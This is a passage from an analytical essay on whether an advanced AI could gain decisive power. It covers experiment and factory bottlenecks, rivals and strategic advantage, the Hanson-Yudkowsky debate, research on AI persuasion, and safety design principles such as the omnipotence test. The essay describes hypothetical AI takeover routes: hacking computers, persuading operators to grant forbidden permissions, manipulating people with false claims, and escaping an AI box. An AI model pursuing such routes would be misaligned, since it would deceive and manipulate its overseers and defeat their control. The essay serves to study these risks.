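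The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers the Human Genome Project as an example of people steadily removing bottlenecks. Planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment. This supports the claim that a bottleneck can disappear quickly, but the project still took 13 years, and people had to develop the better equipment first.

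The need for experiments also limits research on AI itself, although these experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that if AI systems were improving their own software faster and faster, there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power for experiments would not slow them until the late stages. If so, an AI could become far better at thinking well before it could do much more in a laboratory or a factory.

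### Designing nanotechnology without repeated trials

The early forecasts of near-absolute physical power relied on molecular nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI goes from protein designs to working molecular machines in about a week, which leaves little time for failed attempts. The scenario therefore depends heavily on whether an AI could get such machines right with very few trials.

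Living cells show that tiny self-replicating machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the book's supplement, gives the example of algae, which are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. A good designer might improve on living cells, because evolution can only make small changes to what already exists. For instance, proteins owe their folded shapes mostly to forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond.

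The page treats the time needed to invent such technology as a separate question. People could see from birds that flight was possible, yet inventors failed for centuries to build a flying machine. Similarly, we can't infer from the existence of algae how quickly an AI could design something better.

Sceptics point out that an engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have thoroughly measured how each chip behaves. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of parts for machines built atom by atom. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but no computer can solve them exactly for a large molecule, so researchers use approximations and check them against experiments. Defenders of fast nanotechnology answer that an AI could invent better approximations and check them against calculations that take more computing power. They add that it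 would need to simulate only a few small building blocks in detail, which it could then combine like chips on a board.

One attempt to build with diamond shows that simulations can miss practical obstacles. In the 2000s, researchers led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle designed a tool tip meant to place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The germanium version of the tip failed four times out of five in one simulation, but succeeded every time in a later, more detailed one. In 2008 a group under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham began trying to do this kind of work in the laboratory. After ten months it had only a few poor images of the diamond surface, partly because the microscope's tip was so difficult to repair after touching such a hard material. The group switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with.

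This project was small and had little money, so it doesn't show how long a huge effort by AI systems would take. But the obstacle was a practical detail of microscopes and diamond, about which hardly any data existed. A cleverer designer might have suspected a problem there but been unable to calculate how serious it was.

The best evidence on the other side is AI's success at predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI working this out, which many people in 2008 thought would be extremely hard. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the folded shapes of most proteins, and Amodei cites its success, after people had spent decades on physics modelling, as a proof of principle for AI in biology. However, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined. An AI that starts from proteins, as in Yudkowsky's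 scenario, could use that archive, but there is no comparable archive for an AI that starts from diamond.

An AI could also include the trials in its plan. The book's supplement suggests that a fast AI could design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, then run experiments through it without waiting for human technicians. This might make later experiments far faster, but the AI would first have to get the bacterium made and working by slower methods.

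Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long AIs would take to develop particular technologies. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) argue that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. They propose choosing a technology, such as nanotechnology, and working out how soon a large number of AIs could develop it if they matched human experts and worked at human speed, or a hundred times faster. If a billion AIs at the level of top experts could do it within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double it in weeks. No such calculation supports Yudkowsky's figure of a week for nanotechnology, or the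 sceptics' guesses of years or decades.

### Rivals and decisive strategic advantage

While an agent waits for its experiments and factories, others can act. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for complete world domination. Such an actor could form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the top level that can solve the world's major coordination problems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom explains that a world government is only one possible type, and that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

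According to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, past leading technology projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The value of such a lead depends on the speed of progress. If the abilities of AI systems double every year, a six-month lead makes a project's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every week, the same lead makes them about 67 million times as capable. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry much more about one actor taking over.

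Bostrom sets a low threshold of ability for a "wise singleton", a patient actor without opponents, called the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. It is low because nobody is working against the singleton, and *Superintelligence 8* notes that great strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough to pass it. Humanity has the ability but is not a singleton, because people and countries have conflicting aims and spend much of their effort working against one another.

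Rivals also take away the option of waiting. A wise singleton can spend a century developing a technology it lacks. An AI that expects a more capable system with different goals to appear next year may have to act now, with a worse chance of success, or give up.

In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered this conceivable but unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a modest lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined.

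One reader objected that the team would not need to outproduce the whole world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to rob everyone without serious consequences. But he agreed that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world.

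Other readers discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with a few hundred men. European diseases killed many of the defenders, and large numbers of local people joined the Spanish side, so these were not cases of a small group defeating millions through better technology alone. One reader answered that an AI could gain allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. That is a fair point, but the AI's influence would then depend partly on how well it could persuade people to join it, and on whether they stayed loyal once they saw what it was doing.

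Grace adds that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies of it. If a thousand companies each run a copy, a plan that works against human defenders may fail against the other 999 copies. This protection would disappear if the copies cooperated against their owners.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

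In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a debate on a blog, mainly about whether one AI could leave all its rivals behind. MIRI later published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a fast, local increase in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky explained, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, that "fast" meant weeks or hours, after which a single AI would be far smarter than anything else around and able to make decades' worth of technological progress in a short time, probably including molecular nanotechnology. Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people inventing many technologies that gradually build on one another, according to the summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

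Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to make still better tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and deliberately used its own inventions to develop better ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. A small team cannot supply all of these insights, even if it has the most important ideas first.

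Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better precedent for AI than Engelbart's team. He attributed much of the difference to "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output improves its ability to produce more. The mouse made Engelbart's team somewhat more efficient but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI might redesign the system that does the designing. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs.

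Hanson listed conditions that affect whether one competitor dominates, and Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. Domination is more likely when each success makes the next one easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when whoever seizes a resource first can easily keep it. It is less likely when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or depend on one another for supplies. Hanson believed that information had leaked more easily over the course of history, so the first farmers and industrialists gained less of an advantage over others than the first living things did. Yudkowsky expected an AI's ability to improve itself to outweigh such leaks.

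These conditions also mean that an agent's abilities alone do not determine its influence. If an AI finds a flaw in the software that banks use, it can control their computers until the banks notice and repair the flaw. If the banks have equally capable AI systems searching for flaws, they may repair this one before the AI can use it, which would leave the AI with much less influence even though its skill is the same.

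### Capability and economic effect in 2026

Mathematics is close to a pure thinking task because it needs no laboratory or building permit, and a computer can check a formal proof. AI has progressed extremely fast in it. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version. In early December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

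The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This progress is far faster than that of the industrial revolution, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but it took about a year rather than weeks or hours, and more than one company is making it.

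The economy as a whole has changed much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years.

One interpretation is that lasting bottlenecks limit the economic effect of more capable AI. Suppose a third of all working hours go to tasks that AI could do instantly and at no cost, and the rest of the work stays the same. People could then produce the same output in two-thirds of the time, so output per hour would rise by half. This would be a very large gain, but a smarter AI would add nothing more until it could also speed up the building, nursing, driving and waiting that make up the other hours.

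The other interpretation is that the effect is delayed and will grow. American factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to suit the motors. Companies may need to reorganise around AI in a similar way. The dates also explain some of the delay, because Anthropic published the 41.3 percent result in November, after the period that the productivity figure covers. People can also remove some obstacles. For example, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends cutting bureaucracy that makes it unnecessarily hard for governments to use advanced AI.

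Both explanations are probably partly right, but we cannot tell from the 2026 figures how much each contributes. If the delay is mostly a lag, productivity should grow faster over the next few years, first in work such as software and design, where few steps require waiting for physical processes. If the bottlenecks last, AI could complete nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index while the economy grew only somewhat faster than before.

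Productivity is also an indirect measure of influence. Denain and Ho point out that even if we knew AI would raise world output a hundredfold, we would not know whether it could develop bioweapons or nanotechnology to take over the world. Companies adopt AI slowly partly because managers, customers and regulators must agree to it. An AI acting against people's wishes would not wait for their agreement, so slow adoption is only weak evidence that such an AI would gain influence slowly. It would still have to wait for experiments and construction, and it would face opponents that a commercial product does not.

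## Influence over human minds

An AI that could persuade anyone to do anything would escape many of the limits imposed by scarce resources and rivals. It could persuade laboratory owners to run its experiments and opponents to join it. An advanced AI's potential influence therefore depends heavily on how well people can resist persuasion.

In 2002, Yudkowsky made the strongest claim of this kind, that a superhuman AI could probably take over a human mind through text alone. Read literally, this requires that for any person and any action, some sequence of words would lead that person to take that action, and that the AI could find those words. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky argued that when people cannot think of any argument that would change their minds, this shows only that their own search has failed. That is true, but a failed search is no evidence that such an argument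 exists. Even if the right words exist, the AI would have to find them before the listener walked away, with incomplete knowledge of the person and perhaps despite some chaotic activity in the brain.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box role-play for people who said they could always just refuse to release an AI. One player acts as the AI, and the other, called the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and the AI player pays the gatekeeper an agreed sum if the gatekeeper does not release the AI.

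The rules that Yudkowsky published after the first two games give each side some advantages. The gatekeeper may resist by any method, including bad logic, dropping out of character and flat refusal, but has to keep talking until the time is up and may not consult friends or a committee. The AI player may lie, and decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and within the game the cure works. The AI player may not offer real money or arrange real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, because the release has to be voluntary.

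Yudkowsky played the AI five times. He won against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. He later played three of the people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars, winning the first game and losing the next two. He then stopped, explaining, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

The transcripts remain unpublished. The rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. One reason Yudkowsky gave for the secrecy is that readers who knew what had worked would insist it would not have worked on them. His only hint has been that there was no especially clever trick. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument about AI, to a personal appeal, or to the thought that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously.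 Only the first two would be of much use to a real AI.

The games show that even a human can sometimes persuade people who have firmly resolved to refuse, since three of the five gatekeepers gave in. But five games are little evidence of how often this would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of the population, three wins out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample was far from random, because Yudkowsky chose the first two gatekeepers for saying they could not imagine being persuaded, while the last three seemed merely curious and had much more money at stake.

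A human player also cannot show what a superhuman AI could do, since such an AI might win where Yudkowsky lost twice. His victories do not show that it would win, because a gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing dangerous will get out. A real AI might have months instead of hours and be able to offer real money, but a real gatekeeper could test the cancer cure and ask a colleague for advice. The games also test only whether the gatekeeper will grant one request, which a person can do without losing control of their mind.

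### How far evidence can move a rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, derives an exact limit on one kind of persuasion. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and convicts only when guilt seems at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run, but cannot lie about the results.

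Suppose there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so knows that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts all 60 incriminated defendants, although only 30 are guilty.

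No other investigation would produce more convictions. A rational listener cannot expect new evidence to raise their confidence on average, because they would then have reason to be more confident already. Over all the possible results, the judge's belief must still average 30 percent. To convict 70 percent of the time, the judge would need a belief of at least 50 percent in 70 percent of cases, and the average would be at least 35 percent. The general rule, when the listener starts below the level needed to act, is

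chance that the listener acts ≤ starting belief / belief needed to act

This formula does not depend on the persuader's intelligence. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 1 percent chance that releasing an AI would be safe, and would release it only if that estimate rose to at least 90 percent. However clever the AI is, evidence alone could persuade this gatekeeper to release it at most about 1.1 percent of the time.

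The model assumes that the judge starts with an accurate belief, updates it correctly, knows exactly how the prosecutor produced the evidence and never changes the standard for convicting. Most people do none of these things reliably. They forget that a speaker has left things out, count the same point twice when they hear it in different words, and accept weaker evidence from people they like.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined how people respond to a persuader when they do not know whether it is reliable. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,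 they came to rely on the helpful AI 67 percent of the time and on the unhelpful one only 21 percent. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right. Each question had two options and was hard enough that participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

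Threats, payment and long relationships fall outside the model because they can change what listeners want as well as what they believe. If someone threatens the judge's family, the judge might convict at a 5 percent probability of guilt, and the formula would then allow a conviction every time. Someone who has confided in an AI every day for a year might do it a favour without being convinced of anything. The formula gives the limit on what evidence can do to an ideal listener, and a persuader who uses other methods or has a less careful listener may exceed that limit.

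### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

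| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the best human persuaders a lot of help. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point.

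The AI's effect varied slightly between experiments, so the last two rows of the table are not directly comparable. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 afterwards. Their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI also had an advantage in speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore ran another version in which the AI's replies were about as short and slow as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

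Slowing the AI down also cut the number of factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Among the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims generally changed opinions more. The amount of information therefore seems to explain most of AI's lead. However, the restriction changed the speed, length and content of the replies together, so this comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

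False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would have discounted evidence from such a source, but these participants mostly could not tell that they should.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

Only months earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had found AI and people about equally persuasive overall. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies.

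The review covered research available up to May 2025, on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and in five of those the message was shorter than 200 words. A short message removes most of AI's advantage in volume, much as the limits on length and speed did in the debater experiment, so the two results are compatible. However, the review had too few studies to confirm this explanation, and neither the model nor the format made a statistically significant difference in separate tests of each factor.

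A more recent experiment also found little effect from one-way messages. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than neutral text did. A small model trained on examples of persuasive arguments moved readers more than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy material. Developers may therefore be able to make a system more persuasive without making it much more capable in general.

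### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment because participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a screen. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and compared them with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, although the sums were tiny.

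AI can also get people to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions using their names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who had already supported the cause, while opinions changed most among those who had not. Much of the AI's success therefore came from getting people to act on views they already held.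 That would help a political campaign, but an AI trying to recruit its own guards would have the harder task of getting people to act for a cause they did not already support.

People can also find an AI convincing without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

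Nobody had told this AI to persuade, so the result does not show what it could have done if it had tried. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as what the human advisers suggested. The users seem to have influenced the AI's advice more than the AI influenced their decisions.

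### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest as they did about forecasting, because they thought trained people were already close to the limit in both. They also complained that earlier tests of persuasion required too little sacrifice. In one, researchers asked participants to donate a £20 bonus, which many people would do willingly.

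Critics reply that the prediction is already failing. Some cite *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in most debates where one side did better. But the topics included whether the United States should keep the penny, and nobody loses anything by changing their mind about that. The donation and petition experiments have a similar weakness, since giving 21 pence to a children's charity or signing a petition one already agrees with is hardly against one's interest.

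Critics also point to reports that link chatbots to the suicides of some users. These cases suggest that long, intimate conversations can endanger vulnerable people, but they do not show how AI compares with trained human persuaders, the subject of the prediction.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test. Persuaders argued for right or wrong answers while quiz-takers tried to earn cash rewards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. When it argued for wrong answers, the quiz-takers became less accurate and so acted against their own interest, but only because they did not realize they were doing so.

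Whether this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. If the phrase includes people who have been deceived about where their interest lies, the quiz is evidence against the prediction, although the human persuaders were not trained professionals. If it means knowingly accepting a serious loss, none of these experiments tests the prediction.

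It is difficult to test AI's influence over people ethically. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for Google DeepMind, whose safety framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. The researchers said that deliberately causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they used invented investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups, with small bonuses at stake. Talking to the AI made people significantly more willing to commit money than reading information cards did, but only in the investment task. In that task, participants thought they had a chance of doubling their money.

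The same research gives a reason not to judge a system's influence by how manipulative it sounds. When the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, it used them in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy.

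The evidence weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more than their prediction. If human persuaders were already close to the limit, AI should not have beaten champion debaters at changing opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the AI won only because it wrote faster, and that their prediction allows people simple automated tools, whereas the debaters could not even paste in prepared text. That would be a fair defence of their view of human skill, but AI would keep its speed advantage outside an experiment, where nobody makes it write slowly.

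The prediction also offers limited reassurance even if it is correct. Human fraudsters already talk people out of their savings. An AI only as persuasive as the best of them could do far more damage than any one fraudster if it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Effects over weeks and months

One conversation may have little lasting effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their experiments. Among those who answered the policy questions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

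An AI that talks to someone every day could renew its influence before it faded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

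The hidden campaign shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, whose chatbot had no such instructions, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that these effects would change a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its case. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention. Even among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of exposure was not the whole explanation. A passing remark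 during a conversation about household bills seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument.

Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot tried harder to persuade might influence each user more but lose more users.

These results are evidence against the fear that a developer could quietly change millions of people's political views by editing a chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI could influence one particular person, because the chatbot in this experiment was told to be discreet and had not been trained to persuade. An AI trying to influence its operator could choose the moment, raise the subject directly and return to it the next day. It would also have more to discuss than basic income,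 since the operator's job would be to talk with it about its work.

Persuasion can also weaken with repetition. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. Jones and colleagues found that trust in an AI adviser tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence that the adviser was wrong. These findings suggest that operators who regularly check an AI's advice against known answers would become harder to mislead. They could still be misled on questions whose answers nobody can check, or by an AI that gave good advice for months before misleading them once.

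Researchers know much less about relationships with AI that last for years. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for studying repeated persuasion, with more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italian adults who took part in four rounds. But taking part in four sessions is very different from relying on the same assistant throughout a career.

### Three grades of persuasive power

An AI could be more persuasive than any human, able to persuade most people, or able to get anyone to do anything. Each of these abilities goes well beyond the one before, but people often treat evidence for the first as evidence for the third.

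There is good evidence for the first in short text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 separate estimates of human persuaders' effects, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest was 4.0 points below AI's average. The experiments did not test speech or face-to-face meetings. They also did not include experienced negotiators or politicians, or the friends, doctors and colleagues whom a listener might trust far more than a stranger.

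Whether AI can persuade most people depends on what it asks for. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants answering quiz questions with two options followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time. Among people who had opposed a policy position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. The best petition strategy added fewer than 24 signatures for every 100 people. The AI succeeded less often when it had to change an existing opinion or get people to take a real action, even though none of these requests required much of people. No experiment has asked people to do something that their job requires them to refuse.

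No evidence supports the third grade. In every one of these experiments, many people did not do what the persuader wanted, even when the request was small. Future systems will be more capable, but AI's present advantage may not keep growing as systems become more intelligent. If that advantage comes mainly from supplying more information, it is limited by how fast people read, and a 294-word reply already takes most people more than a minute. A much more intelligent system would then need a different advantage, such as knowing which argument would work on a particular person. Akbulut and colleagues point out that studies have produced conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes AI more persuasive. These findings leave open what a superintelligence could achieve, but they give no reason to expect that it could persuade anyone of anything.

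A dangerous AI might not need even the second grade. Suppose it could persuade one operator in twenty to grant a forbidden permission, and any of fifty operators could grant it. If they responded independently, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If two particular operators both had to agree, the chance would be 1 in 400. This second figure depends heavily on the operators responding independently. Two operators with the same training, employer and worries might both give in to the same argument, and the second might find it easier to agree once the first had.

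## Unbounded influence as a worst-case assumption

A company that requires two operators to approve every dangerous permission is relying on its AI being unable to persuade them both. Experiments with present systems cannot show whether a much more capable one could. An engineer can instead assume that the AI will get both approvals, then ask what it would do with them.

### The omnipotence test

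Yudkowsky's omnipotence test applies the same kind of assumption to every safeguard at once. The designer supposes that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can choose any outcome directly, then works out what its program would do. If the program might do something destructive, Yudkowsky proposes treating this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power. Otherwise the AI's safety depends on a guess about what it cannot learn or do, and people cannot reliably make that guess about an agent whose strategies they may not foresee.

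The AI can pass the test by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself, without having to use unlimited power well. Designers who worry that the AI will suddenly become much more capable could watch it and pause it if it improves too fast, but this works only if they can react in time. They could instead make the AI measure its own progress, suspend itself after any large gain and wait for approval. As long as the measurement worked, that design would handle a gain that took a millisecond as well as one that took a month.

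Yudkowsky once recommended a design like this to someone who thought such fast gains unlikely, and described the exchange in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security. He answered that guessing the speed should not be the designer's job, and that the code is wrong if the system would hurt people at one speed of improvement but not at another.

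The same reasoning favours lists of permitted actions over lists of forbidden ones. If the AI discovers an action that nobody had thought of, a list of forbidden actions won't rule it out, but an AI limited to a list of permitted actions has to ask before taking it.

Yudkowsky compares the test to an imaginary case in which NASA engineers find that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. They would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly, and fix it, even though no such alignment is due for a hundred years. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives a real example. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, because it shows that the code can behave in ways they did not intend.

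Rocket engineers do rely on some limits on launch conditions, though. A rocket need not survive a hurricane, because the launch team checks the weather. But such a limit protects people only if the launch team keeps to it. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in much colder weather than any earlier launch, although engineers had warned that cold might stop the rubber seals in its boosters from working. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

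Some AI systems would fail the omnipotence test more like the hurricane than the software bug. Imagine a program that assigns hospital beds to minimise patients' waiting time. It does useful work if it can only fill in a timetable, but if it could bring about any outcome, it might choose a world without patients. The goal is faulty in both cases, but it does serious harm only in the second. Yudkowsky intends the test for agents that will act in the rich real world, so a program that can only fill in a timetable might not have to pass it. It is harder to say whether the test should apply to a hospital assistant that can also send emails and spend a small budget.

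### Safe motives first, physical precautions second

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to prevent harm, using the example of an AI that gains internet access. Programmers *direct* the AI when they design it to want to do good with the access and to understand how. They *limit* it when they design it to leave the access alone until they approve the internet as something for it to think about. They *oppose* it when they disconnect its computers and put them in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case it tries to get online anyway. Direction and limitation are part of the AI's design, so they should still work if it got online "on some random Tuesday", when opposition would already have failed.

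In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), Yudkowsky advises designers to work on an AI's motives first, whether to direct the AI or to limit it, as if they had no physical precautions. Only when they expect the AI to be safe without precautions should they add some. At that second stage, they should assume that their work on motives has failed, but that the AI has realistic abilities and cannot break the known laws of physics. Yudkowsky therefore assumes unlimited power when examining the AI's motives and limited power when choosing precautions.

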